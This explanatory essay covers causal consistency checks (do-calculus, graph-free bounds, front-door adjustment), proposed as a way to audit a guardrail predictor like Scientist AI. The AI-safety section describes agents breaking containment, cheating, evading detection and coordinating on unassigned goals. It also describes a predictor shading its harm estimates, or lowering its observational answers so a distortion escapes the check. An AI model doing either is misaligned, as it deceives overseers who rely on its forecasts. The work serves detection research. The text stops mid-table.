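# Testing whether a causal world model's interventional answers agree with its observational answers

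## What is the difference between observing and intervening, and why test a predictor on both?

A causal world model is a learned model that represents which events cause which others and which tend to occur together. An examiner can ask it an observational question, such as how likely an outage is on a computer system that has a certain software patch, or an interventional one, such as how likely an outage is if an engineer installs that patch. The correct answers can differ greatly, even though the questions sound alike. But causal theory shows that if the examiner knows what influences what, the model's answers to enough observational questions often determine what its interventional answers must be to agree with them.

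This makes a consistency test possible. An examiner who doesn't know how often outages happen can still ask both kinds of question and check whether the answers could all be true of one world. The test is most useful when the true answer can't be checked, such as whether an untried action would end in disaster.

The test applies to predictors, which are learned models that return a probability for a stated event, given a stated context. A predictor's observational answer is the probability it gives the event when someone observes that something is true. Its interventional answer is the probability it gives the event if someone makes that thing true from outside.

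### Seeing and doing

A joint probability is the chance that several things hold at once, for example that a system is under strain, has the patch and then fails. A conditional probability, P(y | x), is the chance of y among the cases where x holds. It equals the joint probability of x and y divided by the probability of x, so the full list of joint probabilities determines every conditional one.

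Nothing in that list separates causes from effects. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) describes a program with two sensible rules: wet grass means that it rained, and breaking a bottle wets the grass. Chaining these rules gives the false conclusion that breaking a bottle means it rained. The error arises because the first rule is about finding the grass wet and the second is about making it wet. In probability theory, the vertical bar only means "given that we see", so Pearl adds a symbol, do, for "given that we do". P(rain | wet) is high, but P(rain | do(wet)) is just P(rain), because wetting the grass doesn't affect whether it rained.

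Working out such answers in general requires knowing which variables influence which others. A causal graph is a diagram of these influences, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its value depends on its direct causes and on chance. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlated even when neither affects the other.

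A structural causal model is the full mathematical object behind the graph. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of background variables determined by factors outside the model, a probability distribution over them, the variables of interest, and one function (the mechanism) for each variable of interest. Drawing the background variables from their distribution and running the functions in order gives the observational probabilities. To get an interventional probability, one replaces the function of the variable being set with a constant, leaves the other functions unchanged, and runs the model again. Pearl calls replacing the function "surgery", and do(x) is shorthand for it.

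### The patch example

In this example, a company runs a thousand similar computer systems, each described by three yes-or-no variables. Z is whether the system is under strain, A is whether the patch is installed, and H is whether an outage follows. Engineers are more likely to install the patch on a system under strain, and strain makes outages more likely. The patch also makes outages more likely. So the graph has the arrows Z → A, Z → H and A → H, and Z is a confounder of A and H.

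Half of the systems are under strain, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. Engineers have patched 80% of the strained systems and 20% of the calm ones. The chance of an outage is 0.05 for a calm system without the patch and 0.15 for a calm system with it. For a strained system it is 0.20 without the patch and 0.40 with it. In whole systems, the company's records look like this:

| Condition | Patch | Systems | Outages |
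|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No | 400 | 20 |
| Calm | Yes | 100 | 15 |
| Strained | No | 100 | 20 |
| Strained | Yes | 400 | 160 |

In the observational records, 175 of the 500 patched systems had outages, so P(H=1 | A=1) = 0.35. Of the 500 unpatched systems, 40 had outages, so P(H=1 | A=0) = 0.08.

If an engineer installs the patch on all thousand systems, regardless of their state, the 500 calm ones produce 75 outages on average and the 500 strained ones produce 200, so P(H=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.275. If the engineer instead removes the patch from every system, the averages are 25 and 100, so P(H=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.125.

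| | With the patch | Without the patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing A | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Setting A | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

The same two outage rates for patched systems, 0.15 and 0.40, go into both answers. Only the weights change:

P(H=1 | A=1) = 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.35

P(H=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275

Finding the patch on a system is evidence of strain. Four out of five patched systems are under strain, so an observer who sees the patch should raise the probability of strain from 0.5 to 0.8, which also raises the outage forecast. Installing the patch is no evidence of strain, because the engineer would have installed it whether or not the system was under strain, so the probability stays at 0.5. (The second line is a simple case of an adjustment formula, which computes an interventional answer from observational ones.) The patch itself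 adds 0.10 to the outage risk of a calm system and 0.20 to that of a strained one, or 0.15 on average. The remaining 0.12 of the observed gap comes from strain, which is more common among patched systems.

When patients choose their own treatment, those who take it differ in background from those who do not, which distorts the comparison. Randomised trials exist to remove this distortion. Pearl explains that assigning treatment by coin flip cuts the link between background and treatment, because nothing about the patient affects the coin. Intervening in a causal model cuts the same link by changing the model's equations.

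Observing and intervening can even give opposite answers about whether a treatment helps. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients who take a drug survive with probability 0.74, and those who do not survive with probability 0.32. Yet survival would be 0.25 if everyone were given the drug and 0.40 if no one were. In their model, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease, and nearly all of these people show a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe the drug. The people who take it are therefore mostly those who were going to do well anyway, and it kills everyone without the resistance. A hospital that based its prescribing on the observational figures would give a harmful drug to more patients.

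The two kinds of answer can therefore differ without the predictor being wrong. A predictor that returned 0.35 for both questions about the patched systems would be wrong, because it would have treated an intervention as an observation. A difference is an error only when the causal structure does not allow it. Suppose a predictor gets every observational number above right and works from the graph above, but puts P(H=1 | do(A=1)) at 0.20. The only value consistent with that graph and those observational probabilities is 0.275. The predictor's causal residual is its direct interventional answer minus the value computed from its own observational answers, which here is 0.20 − 0.275 = −0.075. One can calculate the residual without knowing whether any of the predictor's numbers are true.

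Answering the interventional question requires the graph as well as the records. If the arrow between strain and patch ran the other way, so that installing the patch put systems under strain, the company's records could be the same, but the right answer to both questions would be 0.35, because strain would be one of the patch's effects. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observational probabilities almost never determine interventional ones without some further assumption about the causes.

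Researchers disagree about how far this goes beyond ordinary probability. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position* that causal questions need no special notation. Their running example has the same graph as the patch example. The severity of a headache influences both how much aspirin people take and how long the headache lasts. In their simulated data, people who take more aspirin therefore have longer headaches, even though aspirin shortens a headache of any given severity. They write down one joint probability model that covers both the world as observed and the world after the intervention, and state which parts the two worlds share. For the patch, the outage rates and the share of strained systems stay the same, but the way engineers choose which systems to patch does not, and the answer is again 0.275.

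A causal residual seems to be an ordinary violation of the laws of probability in a larger model that includes an assumption about what an intervention leaves unchanged. This added assumption lets a causal check test more than a plain probability check does, but if the assumption is wrong, an honest predictor can fail the check.

### Why the test matters for AI safety

The immediate motive is a worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that no one had specified. One response is to have another AI system check what such agents propose to do, but this only helps if the checker has no goals of its own.

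Scientist AI is a proposed checker of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. Its world model generates theories to account for the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions and reports how uncertain it is. The paper proposes using the system for scientific research, for building later AI systems more safely, and as a guardrail that blocks an action or answer when the predictor puts the added probability of harm too high. LawZero, which is developing the system, started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

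*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) narrows the proposal to its central part, the predictor. Training is meant to push the predictor towards the probabilities that a careful reasoner would reach from a fixed body of data. Most of that data records that somebody said something, so the predictor has to judge whether the claim is true. No step of training may reward the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, and a predictor with no stake in those effects is called disinterested.

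Many of this predictor's uses depend on interventional answers. An agent's proposed action is an intervention. So is the release of a forecast, which can move a market or an election, so the 2026 paper requires the predictor to answer questions of the form "what follows if this answer goes out?" Its guardrail compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the predicted harm from withholding it. Observational answers would mislead such a guardrail. Suppose the company's guardrail blocks any change that raises the chance of an outage by more than 0.20. If it used the observational gap of 0.27, it would block the patch, even though the true effect of 0.15 is within the limit.

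Interventional answers are also harder to check. The company can score the observational answers, 0.35 and 0.08, against its own records. But if the guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the forecast of harm was accurate.

That leaves room for outcome-directed distortion, a shift in a predictor's answers that makes some outcome in the world more likely and exists because it has that effect. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method makes dangerous predictors rare, since such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training pushes it to do so. But they grant that a hidden optimiser inside the network could still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter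 for safety. They also say that the strict formal version of their training condition is hard to certify from a system's outward behaviour. Much of the design exists only as a list of requirements, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes the work as under way. A check that needs only the predictor's answers would be useful.

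The hypothesis is that a predictor that shades its answers to favour an outcome can be detected because its interventional and observational answers will disagree. A distortion that favours installing the patch has to lower the 0.275. If the observational answers stay honest, perhaps because people can score them, the lowered figure no longer fits them and a residual appears. Fornasiere and colleagues expect something similar, writing that goals should be harder to hide when the system has to spell out its causal reasoning. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a rationale that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion must break the rules of probability somewhere among its stated steps.

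These are arguments, and neither paper measures the effect. The hypothesis could fail if a predictor lowered its observational answers to match its interventional ones, understating the outage rates of patched systems throughout. Its residual would then be zero, and exposing the distortion would require comparing those rates with the records. Honest predictors are also approximate and noisy, so their answers will disagree somewhat even when they aren't trying to influence an outcome, and any distortion has to stand out from this baseline inconsistency. A simpler test is to check for probabilistic inconsistency, meaning answers that together violate the rules of probability. This requires no causal graph, and if it exposes distorted answers just as well, the causal test adds little.

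## Which answers must fit together when no causal graph is known?

Some causal checks need no graph either. They follow from what it means to set a variable from outside, so they hold regardless of which way the arrows point or how many hidden confounders there are. An examiner who doesn't know why systems fail can still apply them to a predictor's answers about the patch.

The simplest requirement is effectiveness, which means that a variable set to a value must have that value. If an engineer sets the patch variable to "installed", the system has the patch, so P(A=1 | do(A=1)) must be 1. Tian, Kang and Pearl (2006), in *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, include this among the properties that all interventional probabilities share. If someone installs the patch and also puts the system under strain, both must hold with probability 1. A predictor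 that returns 0.97 is probably answering a question about an attempt to install the patch, which can fail. Effectiveness is therefore mostly a check on the wording. If the predictor fails it, its other interventional answers may also be answers to a different question from the one the examiner meant to ask.

### Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway

A more productive rule is called consistency, a confusing name because the rule concerns single cases rather than sets of answers. Under this rule, setting A to a changes nothing in a case where A would have been a anyway. Robins (1999), in *Association, Causation, and Marginal Structural Models*, calls it the fundamental assumption that links hypothetical outcomes to observed ones. It holds automatically in a structural causal model. Surgery replaces the patch's mechanism with the constant 1, so if the mechanism would have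 produced a 1 anyway, every later mechanism receives the same inputs as before.

The rule requires that the intervention produce the same state that the records describe. If installing the patch by hand also restarts the system, the outage rate among systems that already had the patch may not apply to the intervention.

Consistency puts limits on every interventional answer. Write H_a for whether a system would have an outage if someone set its patch variable to a, and h for an outage. The systems divide into those where A would have been a anyway and those where it would not:

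P(h | do(a)) = P(H_a = h and A = a) + P(H_a = h and A ≠ a)

In the first group, consistency says that H_a is simply the outcome that occurs, so the first term equals the observational probability P(a, h). Nobody observes the second term. But it cannot be less than zero, and it cannot exceed the size of the second group, which is 1 − P(a). Therefore:

P(a, h) ≤ P(h | do(a)) ≤ P(a, h) + 1 − P(a)

Since P(a) = P(a, h) + P(a, not h), the upper limit equals 1 − P(a, not h). The lower and upper limits are the graph-free bounds.

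In the patch example, 500 of the thousand systems already have the patch. If an engineer installs it everywhere, nothing changes for those 500, and 175 of them have outages. The records don't show how the other 500 would behave with the patch, so anywhere from none to all of them might have outages. The total is therefore between 175 and 675, so P(H=1 | do(A=1)) is between 0.175 and 0.675.

Suppose a predictor gets the observational probabilities right and then answers 0.10. That answer fails because it implies fewer outages than already occur among the patched systems. An answer of 0.20 passes, even though the correct value is 0.275. It implies that if the 500 unpatched systems were patched, 25 of them would have outages, compared with 40 now, so the patch would have to protect them on balance. That is false in the example, but the observational probabilities for A and H don't rule it out.

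The economist Charles Manski first published the bounds as a working paper, *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, credits the epidemiologist James Robins with the same result from the same year. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived the bounds again in *Probabilities of Causation*. They listed every way a yes-or-no outcome could respond to a yes-or-no treatment and found the extreme values that fit the observational data. They also showed that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can narrow them without assuming more. For example, the company would see the same counts of patches and outages whether the patch would protect all 500 unpatched systems or bring all of them down.

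The examiner can tighten the lower limit by assuming that the patch never prevents an outage. Tian and Pearl show that the limit then rises from P(a, h) to P(h), the overall outage rate. That rate is 0.215 in the example, so an answer of 0.20 now fails. This assumption is far easier to defend than a full graph because it concerns a single mechanism.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, use bounds of this kind to test simulators that predict how a real process will respond to interventions. They extend Manski's result to sequences of actions and compare the simulator's outputs with observational records. Their case study uses intensive-care records to test how the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, models sepsis. They call the method falsification because such records can show that a simulator is wrong but cannot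 show that it is right without an assumption such as the absence of hidden confounders. Checking a predictor against its own observational answers has the same limitation, and those answers may themselves be false.

### Comparing interventional answers with each other

The same reasoning works when one intervention is already in place. Suppose someone has set X to x. In some cases Z will then come out as z without any help, and in those cases setting Z to z as well makes no difference to whether y happens. So:

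P(y, z | do(x)) ≤ P(y | do(x, z))

When x is empty, this is the lower limit from before. We can use the general form to compare interventional answers with each other. Suppose the company could also run a load test that puts a system under strain. If the engineer installs the patch everywhere, half the systems are under strain and 40% of those have an outage, so P(Z=1, H=1 | do(A=1)) is 0.20. The predictor's outage probability for the patch and the load test together must be at least 0.20. Applying the rule to systems without an outage gives an upper limit of 0.70.

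Two single interventions together narrow the range much further. Tian and colleagues prove that

P(y | do(x, z)) ≥ P(y, z | do(x)) + P(x, y | do(z)) − P(x, y, z)

The thousand systems show why. If the engineers install the patch everywhere, 500 systems will have both the patch and strain. If the company load-tests every system and the engineers patch as usual, 800 will have both. The 400 systems that have both today belong to each group, so the two groups contain 900 different systems, assuming there are no causal cycles. Under the combined intervention, those 900 systems produce 200 + 320 − 160 = 360 outages. The outcomes of the other 100 are unknown, so the outage rate must lie between 0.36 and 0.46. The correct value is 0.40. An examiner who asks about enough related interventions can therefore get a fairly demanding test without a graph.

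Tian and colleagues also prove that four properties are complete for models without causal loops, even when some variables are hidden. This means that if a full set of answers satisfies all four, some causal model could have produced it. The properties are effectiveness, the absence of loops, a rule about time order, and a family of inequalities that includes the one above. Any further test needs knowledge of the particular causes at work, such as a graph, which can imply extra inequalities even when it contains hidden variables.

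### What happened earlier

An intervention cannot change the probability of anything that happened before it, although observing the same event can, because the event may be evidence of what came before. In the patch example, strain comes before the patch, so installing the patch must leave the probability of strain at 0.5.

This check requires the two answers to be exactly equal. If a predictor returns 0.6 for P(Z=1 | do(A=1)) and 0.5 for P(Z=1), the examiner only has to decide whether the gap of 0.1 is more than noise.

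The examiner needs dates for this, but no theory of what causes what. The question must specify a time, because the patch cannot affect whether the system was under strain last Monday but might well affect whether it is next Monday.

Tian and colleagues describe a check on two variables that works even without dates. In a model without loops, at most one of them can affect the other, so intervening on at least one of them must leave the other's probability unchanged. If two things influence each other over time, their values at different times, such as strain on Monday and strain on Friday, must count as separate variables.

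### The predictor's own released answer

Releasing an answer happens at a particular time, so the time-order rule applies to it too. Suppose a predictor reads the sensors on each system and releases a warning for 90% of the strained systems and 10% of the calm ones. A technician who sees a warning should raise the probability of strain from 0.5 to 0.9, because the warning is evidence of what the sensors showed. Suppose instead that an administrator releases a warning for every system as a drill. These warnings carry no information about the sensors, so the probability that a system was already under strain stays at 0.5. The drill can still affect later events, since staff who read a warning may move work off the system and prevent an outage.

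The Scientist AI proposal makes this a requirement. Bengio and colleagues write the intervention as do(released answer = q), and adding it to a question is allowed to change the predictor's probabilities only for future variables. They require the past to include the training data and everything that could have influenced the data, so an old event that could not have influenced the data might fall outside their definition. An examiner who knows the dates can apply a stricter test, which forbids any change in the probability of an event before the release. To teach the predictor the difference, Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

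A further condition is that a released forecast should still be the predictor's answer after the predictor accounts for the effect of releasing it. Suppose staff respond to an outage forecast of q by easing the load, which changes the chance of an outage to 0.30 − 0.5q. Releasing a forecast of 0.30 lowers the chance to 0.15, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.20 meets the condition because releasing it makes the chance 0.20.

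Sometimes no number meets the condition, and sometimes several do, as with a self-fulfilling forecast. In that case, choosing a number means choosing an outcome. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the code around the predictor, which people can audit, rather than to the predictor.

Ordinary sequence models, which predict the next item from the items so far, can easily get this wrong. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the error self-delusion and explain it with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who is told where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the training data P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. The model then plays without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to finding the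 prize. The correct probability is P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5, because the model chose after the prize was placed and without information about where it was, so its choice is no evidence of the location.

They also simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best. When the model treated its own past pulls as observations, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms and came to favour the best one in all three runs.

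If the model mistakenly counts its own pull of an arm as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Getting no payout should divide those odds by 3. The odds therefore double each time the model pulls the arm and loses.

A language model faces the same problem because its own earlier words and the user's words are in one text. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps claiming cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has corrected it. They expect the error to be small when the rest of the text makes the situation clear and large when the text is ambiguous. They propose letting the model act during training and scoring it on the action an expert would have taken at that point. This requires an expert to be available to respond, and in 2021 they considered it an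 open problem to learn the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone.

An examiner can easily run this check by asking for the probability of an earlier event three times: with no mention of the predictor's answer, given that the predictor released a certain answer, and given that someone else set that answer. The first and third probabilities must match. But an examiner can infer little about motive from a mismatch. The model in the box game has no stake in the outcome, and its mistake comes entirely from how it learned.

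### How much room the bounds leave

The width of the graph-free bounds is 1 − P(a), the probability that the action would not have happened anyway. For the patch that is 0.5 in both directions:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage probability with the patch set on | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| Outage probability with the patch set off | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.125 |
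| Difference | −0.365 | 0.635 | 0.15 |

For a yes-or-no action and outcome, the bounds on the difference are always 1 apart and always include zero, so they can never show whether the patch makes outages more or less likely. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this range is half as wide as it would be with no data, but that such bounds are often of little practical interest because they include zero. Answers on both sides of the company guardrail's 0.20 limit would fall within the bounds.

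The bounds tend to be wider for actions with more than two options, since each option is less common. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives an example with three options in which the bounds run from 0.158 to 0.730, and one with four in which they run from 0.023 to 0.882.

The data give no reason to treat an answer near the edge of the range as more suspicious than one near the middle. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, note that data can fix the ends of such a range but not where the true effect lies inside it. Any preference for the middle comes from prior assumptions. Patterns of independence among additional variables can sometimes narrow the range, as Bellot shows, but only if the examiner assumes that none of the independence is a coincidence and so infers part of the graph.

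The bounds are widest for rare actions. If engineers had tried the patch on only ten of the thousand systems and four of those had failed, the bounds would run from 0.004 to 0.994. A predictor could then put the outage risk at 1% and pass. If the predictor gives an action zero probability, the bounds run from 0 to 1, so any answer about that action's effect passes.

An examiner can narrow the bounds by choosing a context in which the predictor assigns the action a high probability, such as one where an agent has announced that it is about to act. If that probability is 95%, the bounds are only 0.05 wide. But the observational and interventional questions are then almost the same, and a predictor that understates the harm equally in both answers will pass. If nobody has tried the action before, no records exist to expose the understatement. The time-order check works just as well for a new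 action, but it only covers events before the action, and a guardrail has to assess the harm that comes after.

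## What further agreement does a causal graph require?

With a causal graph, an examiner can often replace the wide range that the graph-free bounds allow with a single number.

### When the graph contains every common cause

Take first a graph with no loops and no hidden confounders. The joint probability is then a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For strain (Z), patch (A) and outage (H):

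P(z, a, h) = P(z) × P(a | z) × P(h | z, a)

Each factor describes one mechanism, and an intervention replaces only the mechanism of the variable that someone sets. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, call the consequence invariance: every other variable keeps its old probabilities given its direct causes. Installing the patch therefore removes the factor P(a | z) and changes nothing else:

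P(z, h | do(a)) = P(z) × P(h | z, a)

This is the truncated factorisation. Setting several variables at once removes all of their factors and gives probability 0 to any combination of values that contradicts the settings.

The graph determines which factor to remove. If the arrow between strain and patch ran the other way, the patch's factor would be P(a), and removing it would give the observational answer of 0.35.

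Adding up the truncated product over the values of z gives the adjustment formula:

P(h | do(a)) = Σ_z P(h | a, z) P(z)

The same steps work in a larger graph. Write pa for the values of A's direct causes, and v for the values of all the variables. Removing A's factor is the same as dividing the joint probability by it:

P(v | do(a)) = P(v) / P(a | pa) = P(v | a, pa) × P(pa)

Adding up over everything except the outcome y leaves

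P(y | do(a)) = Σ_pa P(y | a, pa) P(pa)

The division requires P(a | pa) to be above zero. If a predictor assigns zero probability to anyone patching a calm system, the formula's outage rate for patched calm systems is undefined, so there is no value to compare with the predictor's interventional answer.

The examiner doesn't always have to ask about every direct cause. In back-door adjustment, the examiner can instead ask about any set of variables that contains nothing the action affects and blocks every back-door path, meaning every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. The rest of the theory depends on what counts as blocking a path.

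### Three rules for exchanging questions

Association can travel along a path in the graph whichever way the arrows point. On a path through a common cause, such as patch ← strain → outage, or along a chain of causes, learning the middle variable blocks the association. A path through a common effect carries no association until we learn the effect or something it causes. For example, suppose staff open a repair ticket after installing a patch and also after an outage, which gives the path patch → ticket ← outage. Among systems with a ticket, an outage is more likely if the system is unpatched. A set of variables separates two others if knowing the set blocks every path between them.

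The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, has three rules, and each applies this test to an altered graph. To illustrate them, suppose that the patch causes outages only by making memory leaks more common, and let M be whether a system has a leak. Leaks affect 60% of patched systems and 10% of unpatched ones. The probability of an outage is 0.03 without a leak and 0.23 with one in a calm system, and 0.16 without a leak and 0.56 with one in a strained system. These rates exactly reproduce the original records of the thousand systems. The arrows are now Z → A, A → M, M → H and Z → H.

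**Rule 1, dropping an observation.** If X and W separate Y from Z after we erase all arrows into X, then

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The examiner asks how likely a leak is if an engineer installs the patch, and then asks the same question about a system known to be under strain. Both answers must be 0.60.

**Rule 2, swapping an action for an observation.** If X and W separate Y from Z after we erase all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z, then

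P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Here the model must give a 0.40 probability of an outage both for a strained system that turns out to have the patch and for a strained system that an engineer patches.

**Rule 3, dropping an action.** Erase all arrows into X. Then erase the arrows into those Z variables that are not direct or indirect causes of anything in W. If X and W now separate Y from Z,

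P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The examiner asks how likely an outage is if an engineer deliberately causes a leak, and how likely it is if the engineer also installs the patch. Both answers must be 0.395, because in this graph the patch can affect outages only through leaks.

Huang and Valtorta (2012) show in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that Rule 1 follows from Rules 2 and 3, since Rule 2 can replace the observation with an action and Rule 3 can then remove the action. A predictor that passes the checks for Rules 2 and 3 will therefore pass the check for Rule 1.

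The rules also yield the adjustment formula, and the steps help to trace a causal residual to its source:

P(h | do(a)) = Σ_z P(h | do(a), z) P(z | do(a)) (ordinary probability)

= Σ_z P(h | a, z) P(z | do(a)) (swapping the action for an observation)

= Σ_z P(h | a, z) P(z) (dropping the action)

Three more questions are enough to tell why the predictor answers 0.20 when its observational answers imply 0.275. It might answer that installing the patch lowers the probability of strain from 0.5 to 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20. That would break the rule about dropping an action. Or it might give outage rates of 0.10 and 0.30 for calm and strained systems that an engineer patches, against 0.15 and 0.40 for systems found with the patch, which would break the swapping rule. If it passes both checks, its 0.20 contradicts its more detailed interventional answers, which is an ordinary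 probabilistic inconsistency.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

Now suppose that the company never recorded strain. The adjustment formula can't be used, because it needs separate outage rates for calm and strained systems. But the company did record leaks, and those records are enough. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (Freni, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) sets out the derivation in seven steps. The table applies them to the patch and gives the value that both sides must take when the patch, the leak and the outage are all present.

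| Step | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(h \| do(a)) = Σ_m P(h \| do(a), m) P(m \| do(a)) | Ordinary probability | 0.275 |
| P(m \| do(a)) = P(m \| a) | Swap: strain does not affect leaks except through the patch | 0.60 |
| P(h \| do(a), m) = P(h \| do(a), do(m)) | Swap: once an engineer sets the patch, nothing links leaks to strain | 0.395 |
| P(h \| do(a), do(m)) = P(h \| do(m)) | Drop: the patch affects outages only through leaks | 0.395 |
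| P(h \| do(m)) = Σ_a′ P(h \| do(m), a′) P(a′ \| do(m)) | Ordinary probability | 0.395 |
| P(a′ \| do(m)) = P(a′) | Drop: a leak cannot affect an earlier patch | 0.50 |
| P(h \| do(m), a′) = P(h \| m, a′) | Swap: knowing about the patch blocks the path from leak to strain | 0.494 |

Here a′ runs over both values of the patch variable, whatever value a the engineer sets. Substituting each line into the first gives the front-door formula:

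P(h | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(h | m, a′) P(a′)

The company's records without strain contain these outage rates:

| | No leak | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 0.056 | 0.296 |
| Patched | 0.134 | 0.494 |

Half of the systems have the patch, so the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.056 + 0.5 × 0.134 = 0.095 without a leak and 0.5 × 0.296 + 0.5 × 0.494 = 0.395 with one. The outer sum is 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.6 × 0.395 = 0.275, which matches the earlier answer even though the calculation doesn't use strain.

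The formula splits the effect into two parts that the examiner can estimate despite the hidden confounder. Nothing hidden affects both the patch and leaks, so the examiner can read the patch's effect on leaks directly from the observational answers. Strain distorts the comparison between leaks and outages, but only through the patch, so averaging over the patch removes the distortion.

Mao and Little (2025) argue in *Front-Door Reducibility* that the front-door pattern is more common than its strict conditions suggest, because many complicated graphs reduce to it once we merge several variables into one. In one of their examples, a general-purpose algorithm returns a formula that multiplies seven probabilities and sums over seven variables, while the front-door formula for the same quantity has three factors. If every variable is yes-or-no, the predictor must give 64 answers for the first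 factor of the long formula, but only 8 for the matching factor of the short one. Each extra answer can add noise, so an examiner has good reason to look for the short formula.

### Which interventional answers the graph determines

An interventional quantity is identifiable if the graph and the observational probabilities determine it uniquely. Under Huang and Valtorta's definition, this means that any two models with the same graph and the same observational probabilities, all of them positive, must give the same interventional answer. Finding one such pair that gives different answers therefore proves that the quantity isn't identifiable.

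Suppose that the company recorded neither strain nor leaks, and imagine two worlds. In both, half the systems are under strain and engineers patch exactly those. In one world, a system has an outage whenever its patch doesn't match its state, so a calm system fails with the patch and a strained one fails without it. In the other world, no system ever fails. The records are identical: 500 patched systems, 500 unpatched ones and no outages. But if an engineer patches everything, 500 systems fail in the first world and none in the second. These are the two ends of the graph-free bounds for such records, so in this case the graph adds nothing to them. (A little random failure in both worlds makes every probability positive without removing the disagreement.)

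Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, describe a general proof, using pairs of this kind built from fair coins, that an effect is identifiable exactly when the graph contains no "hedge". A hedge is two groups of variables, one inside the other, where hidden common causes connect the variables within each group and only the larger group contains the action. Their ID algorithm takes a graph and a question and returns either a formula or a hedge. A simpler test covers the effect of a single variable on all the others, which is identifiable unless a chain of hidden common causes connects that variable to something it directly affects. With strain hidden and leaks unrecorded, the patch directly affects outages and shares a hidden cause with them, so it fails this test. Once the graph includes leaks, the patch directly affects only leaks, and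 it passes.

The two pairs of researchers independently proved in 2006 that the do-calculus is complete. If a quantity is identifiable, some finite series of applications of its three rules and ordinary probability steps turns it into a formula made of observational probabilities. So if the ID algorithm fails, no equation based on that graph can give the interventional answer from observational ones. The examiner then needs a stronger assumption, further interventional answers or a test based on inequalities.

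Predictors always answer in some context, so conditional questions matter too. Shpitser and Pearl extend the completeness result to these questions and show that extra context can make an answer identifiable or unidentifiable. In one small graph, an unidentifiable effect becomes identifiable once the question conditions on a third variable. In another, the action has no effect on the outcome, so the interventional answer is P(y), but conditioning on another variable makes the action and the outcome dependent and the answer unidentifiable. The examiner therefore has to check each question with its full context.

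### Counting the constraints

How much does a graph add? Take n yes-or-no variables. An experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes 3^n possible regimes of intervention. If k variables are left alone, the regime has 2^k combinations of outcomes, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so 2^k − 1 of them are free. Adding up over all regimes gives

Σ_k C(n, k) 2^(n−k) (2^k − 1) = 4^n − 3^n

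where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k variables to leave alone. For two variables this gives 7, which matches the list of regimes in Kang and Tian (2012), in *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks*.

The ordinary rules of probability apply within each regime but do not relate one regime to another. A predictor could therefore obey these rules while giving 4^n − 3^n unrelated numbers. Suppose the examiner knows the graph, and it has an arrow between every pair of variables and no hidden causes. The examiner can then use the truncated factorisation to compute every regime from the observational one, which has only 2^n − 1 free numbers. For the three variables strain, patch and outage, that leaves 7 free numbers instead of 37, so the graph imposes 30 equalities.

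Some of these follow from the order of events alone, because an intervention cannot change what happened before it. If the order is known but any of the variables may share hidden causes, (4^n − 1)/3 numbers remain free. The equalities divide up as follows:

| Variables | Free numbers under probability rules alone | Free numbers with the graph | Equalities from the order of events | Further equalities from the graph |
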